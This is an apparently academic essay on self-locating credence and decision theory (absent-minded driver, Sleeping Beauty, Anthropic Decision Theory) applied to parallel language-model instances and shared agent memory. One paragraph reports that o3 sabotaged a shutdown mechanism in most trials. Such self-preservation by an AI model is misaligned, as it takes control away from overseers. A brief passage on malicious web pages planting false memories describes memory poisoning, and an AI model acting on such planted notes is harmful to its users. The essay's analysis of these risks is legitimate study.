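The result depends on the credence of 3/5. A halfer would divide the probability of each possible trip equally among the intersections it reaches. The trip ends at the first exit with probability 1/3, and the remaining 2/3 is divided between the two intersections, so his credence in being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so a causal halfer will want to continue. The only plan he would stick to is to continue with probability about 0.74, which is worth about 1.32, slightly less than the best plan.

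Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a bad bet for someone with halfer credences, in a problem with the structure of Sleeping Beauty. A fair chance event leads to either one visit or two. At each visit, the agent can accept a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one visit and loses $1 otherwise. A halfer accepts at every visit, gaining $1.10 half the time and losing $2 the other half, so the halfer loses money on average but not with certainty.

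### Controlling one choice or both

The driver's two options were equal because he treated his choice at the other intersection as fixed. Suppose he thinks instead that whatever probability he adopts now will also apply at any later intersection. With a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first, continuing with probability p from now on is worth:

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest when p is 1/3, at 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. He therefore wants to exit twice as often as he planned, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein call this conflict a paradox. If his credences keep matching his latest plan, the only plan he won't want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. That plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than tossing a coin at each intersection.

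Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny there is a paradox. They hold that the driver at one intersection can determine only what he does there. Piccione and Rubinstein, replying to critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), consider this plausible but not compulsory. They ask why a driver should think that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

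*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses the driver to illustrate the two ways of reasoning. Suppose he plans always to exit but considers continuing. An evidential driver expects that if he continues now, he will also continue at the second intersection and miss his exit. A causal driver expects to continue once, then exit as planned and get home. No plan he could make in the bar would produce that behaviour, because he would have to act differently at two intersections he can't tell apart. The causal calculation can still show that a plan is unstable, even if the driver could never carry out the recommended change at every intersection.

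The evidential approach works better with halfer credences. Piccione and Rubinstein report a result by Grove and Halpern that, with these credences, a plan has the same expected payoff on the road as it had in the bar. A halfer who treats his choice as settling what he does at both intersections therefore still prefers to continue with probability 2/3. As with the coupons, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer both reach the best plan.

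Grove and Halpern also noticed that a thirder expects 8/5 on the road but 4/3 in the bar. In the bar he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at an intersection he would refuse it. Someone who makes the offer at every intersection can't exploit this difference, because always accepting and always refusing are both worth 4/3 in advance. Aumann, Hart and Perry also show in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives.

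In another version of the paradox, the driver uses a program to calculate his exit probability. After each calculation, he can follow the result or permanently replace the program with one that continues with some other probability. Piccione and Rubinstein don't specify that probability, but suppose it is 1/3. At an intersection, a thirder who expects not to replace the program at any other time values replacing it at 1.8 and keeping it at 1.6, but the trip is worth only 1 if he always replaces it.

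The best policy is to replace the program a quarter of the time, which is worth 1.375, more than any plan in the original problem. If the driver replaces the program at the first intersection, the new one will exit more often at the second, so the replacement carries information that his memory doesn't. An agent that can rewrite itself therefore has a different decision problem from one that can only choose an exit, even if the road and the payoffs are the same.

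Labels would help even more. If two runs have different labels and are equally likely to go first, one can always exit and the other always continue, for an average payoff of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein mention this solution when discussing Gilboa's two-agent model, but the original driver can't use it because he can't tell which agent he is. Silvia Milano and Andrés Perea propose a different solution, in which the driver considers how absent-minded he is, including the possibility that he is absent-minded at only one of the exits.

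### Anthropic Decision Theory

Armstrong's Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT) starts with the decision, without first looking for the right credence and how to use it. It chooses an action based on the agent's goals, the links between the copies' choices, and the probabilities that an outsider would give to each world, and it assigns no probability to being any particular copy. Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's answer to the lottery trick.

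For identical copies, Armstrong relies on three principles:

1. An agent can commit its future copies to a decision, provided that they remember the commitment and share its preferences.
2. The history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same.
3. If two problems have the same set-up, the same possible combinations of choices and the same payoffs for each agent, the agents should decide alike.

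The first principle lets Beauty choose on Sunday for both of her later wakings. The second extends her decision to copies that never had a common predecessor, by treating them as if such a predecessor had planned for them. Armstrong needs the third for selfish copies, because they want different things and the first does not cover them.

The price of the $1 coupon then depends on the agent's goal.

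| Goal | Value of buying at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare of the copies, or a cause they all serve | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Average welfare of the copies | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Own welfare, with identity defined psychologically | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Own welfare, with identity defined physically | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |

Armstrong calls the possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White to distinguish the two kinds of selfishness. On heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be the one. On tails, both exist. A *physically* selfish Beauty cares only about the individual called Beauty, so she assigns zero value to a heads world that contains only Snow White. Her expected value is 1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x). A *psychologically* selfish Beauty identifies with whichever of the two exists on heads, so she counts the loss of x in both heads worlds. On tails,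 neither kind of Beauty cares about the other copy.

With average goals, adding people whose welfare counts also has much the same effect as adding bystanders to SSA's reference class. If the agent averages welfare over its copies and n other people who don't bet, the highest price it will pay is (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n). This is 0.50 with no other people, 0.57 with one and 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as n grows.

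Armstrong also uses goals to explain the presumptuous philosopher. A philosopher who cares about everyone's total winnings will accept extreme odds in favour of the larger universe, because trillions of similar philosophers will make the same winning bet if it exists. A selfish philosopher will bet at even odds. This makes the extreme bet easier to understand, but Armstrong's claim about the selfish philosopher holds only for psychological selfishness. By the reasoning in his table, a physically selfish philosopher would bet like the altruist, and so would accept the extreme odds without any concern for others.

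He treats the Doomsday argument similarly. This argument uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out soon, since we would be more typical among a small total number of humans than a large one. Suppose two independent events each have probability 1/2, and the first would ensure humanity's survival. There will be 1,000 billion people in total if humanity survives and 200 billion if it doesn't. An agent that maximises average welfare values a $1 coupon on the second event three times as much as one on survival. This is because the second event might happen in the smaller population, where a dollar raises the average five times as much. The agent gives both events the same probability, even though its preference looks like a bet on doom.

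Copies are not always identical, so ADT also covers agents whose choices only partly match. A "linking" restricts which combinations of choices the agents might make, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. An ADT agent adopts such a linking with any agent that would do the same. Suppose the copies serve a common cause, and each has a 50% chance of valuing the coupon at five cents more than its face value. They can rely on deciding alike at prices below 2/3, where they all buy, and at prices more than five cents above that, where none do. In between, no copy buys, but the copies can't assume they will decide alike. If they did, one that values the coupon more might buy while another refused, making the assumption false. Copies that want different things also need a fair way to divide their gains, a problem Armstrong leaves open.

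### Causal reasoning that matches the best plan

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) keep self-locating beliefs and look for ones that let causal decision theory (CDT) approve the plan that is best in advance. Their approach also covers problems with an outside predictor. The absent-minded driver faces no such predictor, and his problem comes entirely from the driver himself, according to LessWrong's entry on the *absent minded driver dilemma*.

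In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. If the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, it has put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them. An agent that could commit itself before the prediction would commit to taking only the opaque box.

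In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might work by running a copy of the agent, and the agent might think it is equally likely to be the copy or the original. If it is the copy, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If it is the original, taking only that box costs $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is $499,500, so even a causal reasoner should do it.

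The dispute between halfers and thirders matters again if the predictor is less accurate. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it runs a copy of the agent, so it is right 75% of the time. The agent runs once on heads and twice on tails, so a thirder is 1/3 confident of being the copy and a halfer 1/4. Both take one box when the prize is $1,000,000. If the prize were only $2,500, a commitment to one box would be worth $250 more than a commitment to two. A causal thirder would still take one box, for an expected gain of about $167, but a causal halfer would take both, because taking one would mean an expected loss of $125.

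Cooper and colleagues then consider a case where one agent's choice depends on another's in a more complicated way. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3.

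Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, each time, she ran three copies of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder should have credence 1/7 that she is the real one. With this credence, the best plan satisfies CDT. That plan is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, and it is worth about 2.19. But always defecting (worth 2.08) and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 (worth 1.68) also satisfy CDT. The last of these is the worst plan available, so satisfying CDT doesn't guarantee that a plan is good.

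A method that Cooper and colleagues call generalised generalised thirding doesn't require literal simulations. It considers every part of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as a twin or a predictor. The credence in being in one of the situations where such a part acts is proportional to:

(responsiveness of that part) × (expected number of times the situation occurs)

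Responsiveness reflects how strongly the part's behaviour changes when the agent's policy changes slightly. The agent also treats its act as influencing that part's behaviour, though not necessarily dictating it. If the dependence is differentiable, CDT approves a policy exactly when no slight shift towards any single action would, to a first approximation, raise the expected payoff. The best plan always satisfies this condition.

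But these credences are not unique. In a second version of the twins' problem, one method gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 that she is Dorothea and another gives her 1/6, yet both support full cooperation, which is the best plan. The credences seem to be values that make causal reasoning give the right answer, more than estimates of where she is.

The approach can fail when dependence jumps abruptly, as it would if a predictor filled the box only for agents certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that for at least one problem with abrupt dependence, no acceptable theory of self-locating belief lets CDT approve the best plan. An acceptable theory must give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, treat one's act as making that copy more likely to do the same, and give no credence to situations that have no chance of occurring.

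Their results also require each part to randomise independently whenever it acts, and they show that this assumption is necessary. A more ordinary problem arises if an agent rules out being some of the agents whose choices match its own. For example, twins with differently coloured shoes might know which twin they are and still decide alike. A causal reasoner that gives no credence to being its twin may then reject the best plan.

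Work on games with imperfect recall explains why an agent following CDT can settle on a bad plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the plans a causal thirder can settle on are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of a maximisation problem. At these points, no small permitted change improves the result to a first approximation, but there may be a better plan elsewhere. Finding the best of these points is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *Imperfect-Recall Games* extends the causal approach to several players and shows that every such game has at least one causal equilibrium. A group of forgetful or copied agents therefore always has a stable combination of plans, though it may be a poor one.

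### Whether a policy makes credences unnecessary

If an agent can work out the best policy at the start, its self-locating credence seems unnecessary. The driver's credence of 3/5 only confirms a plan he could have worked out in the bar. One reply is that agents still need credences to learn from new evidence about where they are.

A policy can replace some of this learning. Suppose one run is on server A and another is on server B, and each sees a label that names the right server 90% of the time. Each run then guesses its server and adds $1 to a shared account if it is right. Following the label earns $1.80 in total on average, while always guessing "A" earns $1. This calculation uses only the label's reliability and the payoffs, but the runs behave as if they had started with credence 1/2 and updated on the label.

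If a correct answer on A earned $10 instead, always saying "A" would earn $10, and following the label would earn $9.90. The runs should then ignore the label, although it is as reliable as before. The policy doesn't require a credence, and an outsider can't recover one from it because, as with Adlam's bets, it combines the evidence with the agent's goals.

The reply is more convincing for an agent that doesn't know in advance what it will have to decide. A run might read a log today and need the information next week for a task that nobody has thought of. A policy written for today's payoffs won't help with that task. The run could keep the whole log and work out a new policy from its original assumptions each time, but this would take a lot of storage and computation. A credence summarises the evidence in a form that the run can combine with new goals.

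ADT also takes the outsider's probabilities for each world as given. These are easy to supply when the only uncertainty is a fair coin, but a deployed run may have to work out from its own records how many copies the operator has started. It can begin with a prior over possible worlds and choose a policy for every record it might find, but its goals will then affect how much each record matters. If the operator wants a forecast rather than a decision, ADT can't supply a number until someone specifies how to score the copies' forecasts. As with Fred's successors, totalling the errors gives 2/3 for tails and averaging them gives 1/2.

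An agent with limited time and memory therefore has good reason to keep credences about the world, and probably about its location too. But this doesn't favour the thirder's credences over the halfer's. An agent can learn with either, as long as it also knows whether to count its copies' choices along with its own.

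## Parallel instances of one deployed language model

Companies that deploy a language model usually run many copies of it at once, so cases like the operator with two servers occur in practice. A language model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and a procedure for applying them to text. Given the text so far (the context), the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. An instance is one run of the model on one context.

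One set of weights can serve thousands of contexts in parallel, and each instance normally has access only to its own. Ten instances whose contexts are identical so far are therefore in the same position as the two runs on the servers.

### How parallel instances arise

Most parallel instances belong to separate conversations. They often start from the same system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation, and their contexts diverge when users send different first messages. A developer can also request several continuations of one prompt, perhaps to keep the best. These instances start with identical contexts, which diverge because the software picks tokens partly at random.

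A user can fork a session by going back to an earlier message and continuing differently while the old continuation stays open. Both branches share the transcript up to that point, so this is the closest everyday equivalent of a split.

Agents can also start instances, as when a lead agent divides a job into parts and gives each part to a subagent, often another instance of the same model. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib quote the developer of Kimi K2.5 as saying that the model can direct up to 100 subagents. They also note that someone who copies an agent has to choose whether to copy only the weights, the weights and the system prompt, or the whole conversation. A subagent might mistake itself for the lead agent if it receives the lead agent's entire transcript, but it can't if it receives only its own instructions.

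| Kind of instance | What the instances share at first | What first distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | weights, often a system prompt | the user's first message |
| Several continuations of one prompt | weights and the whole context | the first token that differs |
| Forked session | weights and the transcript up to the fork | the next message |
| Subagents | usually weights and general instructions | the task from the lead agent |

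### What counts as a centre

When one model serves many contexts, it isn't obvious what should count as the agent at a centre. Philosophers have mostly discussed this to work out what users are talking to or what might have a mind, so applying their answers to self-locating credence is a further step.

The simplest candidate is the model itself. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects it in favour of virtual entities tied to conversations. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarise his reasons in *Where is the Mind?*, a model is an abstract function that need not run anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one coherent description. The model also makes a poor centre because the same weights are used in all ten contexts. The answer to "Which context am I in?" would be "All of them", even though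 the computation on each context has no information about which one it is processing.

Hardware is also a poor way to tell instances apart. One conversation can use several chips, and successive messages can go to data centres in different states, while a single chip can process many conversations at once. An instance that knew it was on server A could therefore infer very little about which conversation it was in.

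A third candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that Chalmers compares it to an Amazon shopping cart. Computers around the world maintain the cart, but the customer deals with one persistent virtual object.

Chalmers groups instances into threads because a provider can switch models in the middle of a conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition of a thread as a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. An instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history as its context. This relation is close to the successor relation in rules for changing beliefs. The definition allows two instances to receive the same history, so a forked session produces two threads with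 a common beginning.

Congdon objects that threads exist only at a very fine grain, if at all. Some models send each token to a different subset of their weights, and one could alternate between two companies' models from token to token and probably still get coherent text. Beckmann and Butlin have a good reply to the point about subsets. The choice of subset affects only some of the processing within each token, and all the tokens share the attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

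Attention is also central to Beckmann and Butlin's disagreement with Jonathan Birch, who thinks that the persisting conversational partner is an illusion. He thinks successive steps of the computation share little besides the transcript and the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model passes much more than the transcript from one step to the next. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying a list of 128 numbers. They think this favours virtual instances over both Birch's view and Chalmers's threads.

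Much of this dispute is about how long an agent lasts, which matters less for credence than how many candidates exist at once. As with Schwarz's amoebae, a rule for changing beliefs doesn't need to settle how long an agent lasts. Even if Birch is right and nothing lasts longer than a single step, that step can still be a centre, and the next step can inherit its credences.

The last candidate is the persona, a recognisable character, such as a helpful assistant, that a model can adopt and maintain. Beckmann and Butlin consider two versions, one that ties a persona to an instance and one that ties it to the model. Research on "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, has made both more plausible. The instance version leaves ten candidates when there are ten contexts. The model version has the same drawback as the weights, because one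 persona can be present in all ten.

Arbel and colleagues count agents by their goals, because the law can only deter something that pursues goals coherently. In their opening story, an agent built on a future version of Claude starts 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and they ask whether this makes one agent or 18. If all 18 instances pursue the same goal, the law may have good reason to count them as one. But each instance would still have its own context, and it could share the goal without knowing which of the 18 it is.

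The right count can therefore depend on what the count is for. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* describes a similar choice about welfare, between counting one subject for each conversation thread and one for the whole base model. For self-locating credence, the natural centre is the computation on one context at one stage, because that computation has a particular body of evidence and produces an answer from it. This choice of centre extends the views of Chalmers and of Beckmann and Butlin, who don't propose it themselves.

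### Ten instances and two tasks

Suppose a provider starts ten instances with the same opening text, which includes the true statement that seven of them will receive task X next and three will receive task Y. Before any task arrives, each instance has to state how likely it is to receive X. Counting instances gives a probability of 0.7.

This question is easier than Dr Evil's. Dr Evil's memories record one candidate's life, which gives him a reason, good or bad, to think he is that candidate. The prefix doesn't record any one instance's past, so the instances have no original to favour. None of them is deceived, so a bias against deceived copies wouldn't change their credences either.

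The routing process also has known frequencies. If the provider assigns the tasks by shuffling seven Xs and three Ys, each instance has a 70% chance of getting X. The uncertainty then resembles what Adlam calls superficial, and even dadadarren's perspective-based view allows a probability. If the provider instead uses a fixed list that gives X to instances 1 to 7, the uncertainty is pure, and Adlam and dadadarren would both deny that an instance must assign 0.7 to having X. But as with the identical files on the servers, shuffling the instances before applying the list would change nothing the instances could observe.

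The number of instances is fixed as well, which removes the source of most of the earlier disputes. If each instance states a credence q in receiving X, their average inaccuracy on the Brier score is:

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

The average score is lowest when q is 0.7, at 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 0.5. Adding the ten scores instead of averaging them multiplies the result by ten, so 0.7 is still the best answer. Bets also support an answer of 0.7. Suppose each instance can buy a coupon that pays $1 if it receives X, and a dollar is worth the same to all of them. Buying is worthwhile at any price below $0.70, whether the instances share an account or have separate ones, and whether they reason causally or evidentially.

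The credence is harder to calculate when the number of instances varies. For example, the provider might start 10 instances on quiet days, seven of them for X, and 30 on busy days, nine of them for X. Quiet and busy days are equally common, and the prefix gives these figures but not the date. Averaging the two rates gives an instance a credence of 0.5 that it is working for X, while counting instances gives 16/40, or 0.4.

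If both kinds of day really occur, all the instances belong to one world, and dividing credence equally among matching centres gives 0.4 without assuming SIA. A halfer who accepts indifference within a world should agree. Despite the resemblance to the Sleeping Beauty problem, the dispute between halfers and thirders arises only if a coin decides the kind of day and the provider never runs the system again. A halfer would then say 0.5 and a thirder 0.4. Deployed models usually run day after day, so their frequencies are more often real than those in cosmology.

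An instance might also not know the routing figures. Suppose it thinks the split between X and Y is equally likely to be 7 to 3 or 3 to 7. Before it sees its task, its credence that it will receive X should be 0.5. If it then receives X, its credence in the 7-to-3 split should rise to 0.7. It must treat "*I* received X" as evidence to get this result, because "some instance received X" is certain on either hypothesis and would leave the credence at 0.5. So even an instance that knows its own task can learn something about the whole system from it.

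### How the task settles the matter

The uncertainty rarely lasts, because the task normally reveals where the instance is. If only instances assigned to X see a request to translate a contract, reading that request raises an instance's credence that it is assigned to X from 0.7 to 1. The model also processes the whole message before it writes anything, so it usually produces no output while it is uncertain. The 0.7 matters only if an instance has to act before it reads the task, such as by loading one of two software libraries.

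Sometimes the first message is ambiguous. Suppose it contains a line that appears in 20% of X tasks and 80% of Y tasks. The credence in X should fall to:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37

This is ordinary conditionalization, and the routing frequency has simply taken the place of a prior.

Instances' contexts can also differ without giving them any useful information, for example if each instance writes a few random words before its task arrives. Elga's principle then no longer strictly applies, because it covers only indistinguishable states. But the random words are unrelated to the routing, so an instance that wrote "blue" should still have a credence of 0.7.

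### Duplicate computations, caches and pauses

The problem of duplicated experience would arise in practice if the provider ran every X request twice, in case of hardware failure, and discarded the second result whenever the first was sound. There would then be 14 computations for X and three for Y. The credence in X would rise from 0.7 to 14/17, or about 0.82, if each computation is a centre, but would stay at 0.7 if identical computations count once.

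The choice does not affect what the instances should do, provided that each pair gives the same answer. The two computations in a pair for X then produce one useful result, so each counts as half. The fourteen computations for X therefore count as seven, and the balance between X and Y is again 7 to 3. A developer who checks forecasts against the results that users receive will also find that 0.7 is accurate. The higher figure is correct only if the developer scores the forecast once per computation, including the discarded ones.

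Caching raises the opposite problem, since it reduces the number of computations. For each token, the model's attention layers produce "keys", which indicate what kind of information is there, and "values", which contain the information. The software stores these in a cache so that it can reuse them when processing later tokens. If ten contexts have the same prefix, a server can compute the prefix's keys and values once and use them for all ten instances.

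With such a cache, a single computation processes the prefix and then has ten successors, whereas without one there are ten computations from the start. On Schwarz's view, the single computation can't sensibly wonder which task it will receive, any more than Fred could wonder about his moon. Once the ten instances have separated, each can ask which task is coming, and the credence is 0.7 with or without the cache.

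The order in which the server copies the cache shouldn't matter either, because otherwise a provider could change what its instances ought to believe by reorganising its storage. The server might send one copy to each of two machines, then start seven instances for X on the first and three for Y on the second. No beliefs are updated while a cache is in storage, so under the rule that treats splits as separate only if a run updates between them, this is a single split into ten, and the credence in X is 0.7. Dividing credence equally at each copying would instead give X a credence of 0.5.

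Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, observes that a computer running a language model can stop after any token and resume after any delay without changing what the model eventually writes. It can also stop between messages or, in principle, partway through calculating a token. Shanahan contrasts this with a child catching a ball, because the child's brain can't pause while the ball keeps moving.

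A paused thread is not considering any evidence, so an instance that is wondering where it is can rule out being paused. But it makes more sense to count each thread once at each stage than to weight threads by their running time. Suppose the seven X instances process the question in a second and the three Y instances, on slower machines, take a minute. Weighting by running time would give X a credence of 7/187, or about 0.04, even though all ten instances go through the same sequence of states and seven of the ten answers come from instances that will receive X.

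This depends on the instances having no information about time. Shanahan's discussion deliberately leaves out systems that use tools or remember earlier conversations. An agent that can read a clock could notice a long delay, and if delays were more common before Y, noticing one should lower its credence in X.

### What models say about themselves

How models describe themselves is a separate question from what a rational instance should believe. Some of the best evidence on how they describe themselves comes from *Models differ in identity propensities*, a post on experiments in which models rated descriptions of what they are. In each trial, a system prompt assigned the model one identity. The model was then told that its identity might change, and it gave its reasons before rating each possible replacement.

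In the first experiment, 15 models from six companies each worked with seven prompts. Two described natural identities: the trained weights, and the character that emerges from them. Another restated the weights prompt in different words, and the other four were controls. The scale ran from −2 to +2, with these average results:

| Identity in the prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Weights | +0.59 |
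| Character | +0.58 |
| Weights, in different words | +0.58 |
| Professional role | −0.02 |
| Member of a research programme | −0.81 |
| List of behavioural rules | −0.96 |
| Weights, with built-in contradictions | −1.72 |

The nearly identical scores for the two versions of the weights prompt suggest that the models were responding to its meaning and not just its wording. The last prompt contained contradictions, such as describing each instance as both "fully you" and a completely separate entity, and many models pointed these out in their reasons.

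The second experiment tested 13 models on six ways of defining a model's identity: the instance, the weights, all the instances running at once, the model family, the character, and the model together with its tools and memory. A seventh prompt contained only the model's name and a statement that it was an AI assistant. With this minimal prompt, models preferred to switch to another identity 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 rated character highest. But when a prompt assigned any of the six fuller identities, models chose to keep it between 75% and 96% of the time.

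Some models showed strong preferences among identities. Given the minimal prompt, Grok 4.1 rated the character identity 4.82 out of 5 and the single-instance identity 1.18. GPT-5.2 never chose to remain a collective of all running instances. On average, however, models told they were a single instance rated that identity 4.95, and models told they were a character rated that identity 4.96.

These results concern preferences between descriptions, not degrees of belief. A model's attachment to an identity may also be weak evidence that the identity is coherent. In a follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, the experimenter wrote contradictory versions of all six boundary prompts and tested models on mixtures of these and coherent ones. The title suggests that some of the contradictory identities were also stable.

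Arbel and colleagues infer from models' behaviour that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the prompt added that the machine held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, models that had already resisted shutdown did so more often. Concern for copies could explain this, but the added sentence also makes the situation more dramatic, and a model could be following the pattern of stories about threatened machines. Even if the inference is right, it is about what the models value, not their beliefs about where they are.

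The identity experiments show that questions about a model's location can be ambiguous, because "you" can mean the weights or a single conversation. If a prompt tells each of the ten instances that it is the weights, "Both" is a reasonable answer to "Which task will you receive?". An instance that takes itself to be a single conversation should say that X is 70% likely, but the two needn't disagree about anything else. Asking how likely the next message *in this context* is to contain task X avoids the ambiguity, and the answer should be 0.7 whatever identity the prompt assigns.

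A model's next-token probabilities may be more informative than its statements. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and each example adds to the total error. If a prefix came before X in 70% of examples and before Y in the rest, training would push the model's probability for X towards 0.7. If the examples came from the quiet and busy days, training would push it towards 0.4, the figure from counting instances. But a provider usually decides on its routing after training, so the model would have to work out the answer from the prefix, and later training for conversation could change how it does so.

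No well-known test from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure this directly or give models disguised Sleeping Beauty cases, though one may exist. A basic test would vary the routing figures in the prefix and check whether the model's stated probabilities change to match. A harder test would use a coin toss to set the number of instances, so that halfers and thirders give different answers. It would need an unfamiliar story, because a model that answers "1/3" to the original Sleeping Beauty problem may only be repeating an argument from its training data.

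## Instances that write to a shared memory

An instance that has read its own task knows which context it is in, but it doesn't know what the other instances have found out since they separated. Some developers let instances pass on what they learn through a shared memory, which several instances write to and later ones read. A note in that memory may contain words like "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things for the reader than they did for the writer.

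### Three designs

Anthropic, which develops Claude, offers folders of notes that several agents can edit. According to its *Using agent memory*, each session normally starts with a fresh context, but a developer can attach a "memory store", which appears as a folder of text files. The agent reads and edits these with its ordinary file tools, and the changes then reach the other sessions that share the store. Different agents can have different access to the same store, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

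OpenAI's coding agent Codex instead writes memories in the background. Its user guide, OpenAI's *Memories*, says Codex waits until a conversation thread has been idle for a while before turning the useful parts into local files. OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), a technical document from the Codex source code, describes how a model extracts a record from each eligible thread and another agent then consolidates a selection of these records into a shared set of files. New sessions start with a summary of these files. Codex cuts the summary off at 5,000 tokens, according to *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026), a third-party guide.

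The third design consolidates many sessions at once. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process in which a model reads a memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. The old store stays unchanged, so the developer can discard the new one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* presents the process as a way to find patterns that a single agent can't see, such as recurring mistakes.

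| | Anthropic's memory stores | Codex memories | Anthropic's dreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | whatever agents choose to write, and a history of changes | preferences, workflows, project conventions, known pitfalls | a reorganised store, with new patterns from the transcripts |
| Dropped | the rest of what a session built up | active and short sessions, secrets, memories that have gone unused for too long | duplicates, and entries that are out of date or contradicted |
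| Readers | sessions to which a developer attaches the store | later Codex sessions with memories switched on | later sessions, if the developer adopts the new store |

The design of a shared memory affects what a reader can conclude from it. Anthropic's change history links each edit to a session, but developers access it through a separate interface, so an agent that only opens the files may not learn who wrote a note unless the writer signed it. Codex prioritizes memories that earlier sessions cited often, but frequent citation doesn't make a memory more likely to be true. Dreams replace a contradicted entry with the latest value. This is right for a setting that has changed, but if two tests of the same unchanged thing disagree, keeping only the latest result discards useful evidence.

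### Merger or testimony

An instance that reads a note could treat it as a belief inherited from a predecessor or as another agent's report. If reading is a kind of merger, Meacham's mixture rule applies, and the instance starts from the writers' credences. If the note is testimony, the instance starts from its own credences and considers how likely the note would be if the claim were false.

Chalmers tests whether one instance is another's successor by asking whether it receives the other's conversational history. Applying this test to shared memory is an inference, but it suggests how to distinguish succession from testimony. A new instance that receives the complete transcripts of two earlier ones is a successor to both, which is probably as close as current language models come to a merger. An instance that reads only a note hasn't received the writer's history, so the note is testimony.

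A new instance that reads the complete transcripts of two others has all their evidence, but it still isn't the bit-for-bit merger of the lottery puzzle. The model reads one transcript after the other, and the first affects how its attention layers process the second, so the new instance doesn't reproduce the internal states of both writers. Two copies that started with the same credences should still agree once they share all their evidence, and merger and testimony then lead to the same answer.

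Whether the reader counts as the writer's successor can matter when the reader receives only a conclusion. If so, one could extend Schwarz's case for keeping old beliefs after losing the evidence for them, and say that the reader should keep the writer's confidence without seeing what supported it. But a language model can do this only if the note records how confident the writer was. If the note says "probably the database", the reader can't tell whether the writer was 60% or 90% confident.

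An instance that reads a note may also have reasons to doubt it that the writer lacked. *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide, warns that a malicious web page could trick an agent into writing false content to a memory store, which later sessions would trust. A reader that treats notes as testimony would naturally ask whether a note is reliable, and it can still adopt the writer's confidence if it trusts the writer.

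Treating shared memories as testimony also works when one store has many readers, because a report means the same thing however many agents read it. If every reader were instead a successor of every writer, each new session would be another branch in a split, and the rules for splits would have to divide the writers' credence among all the sessions the operator happened to start.

### What summaries leave out

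In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost when instances pass on summaries. They used 11 legal document-review tasks and planted 73 conflicts by changing a number in some documents but not in others. Three models did each task twice under each of three policies, with roughly equal spending. Under the first policy, a single agent did all the work. Under the second, a lead agent could choose to use workers. Under the third, workers had to read separate sets of documents and report to a lead agent that couldn't open the documents.

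| | Single agent | Delegation optional | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both conflicting numbers | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The agent in charge received both | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report correctly flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the agents found more of the conflicting numbers but flagged fewer conflicts. The workers read both numbers in 301 cases, but their reports contained both in only 106 of these (35%). If the conflicting figure is in another worker's documents, a worker who sees one revenue figure has no reason to think it matters.

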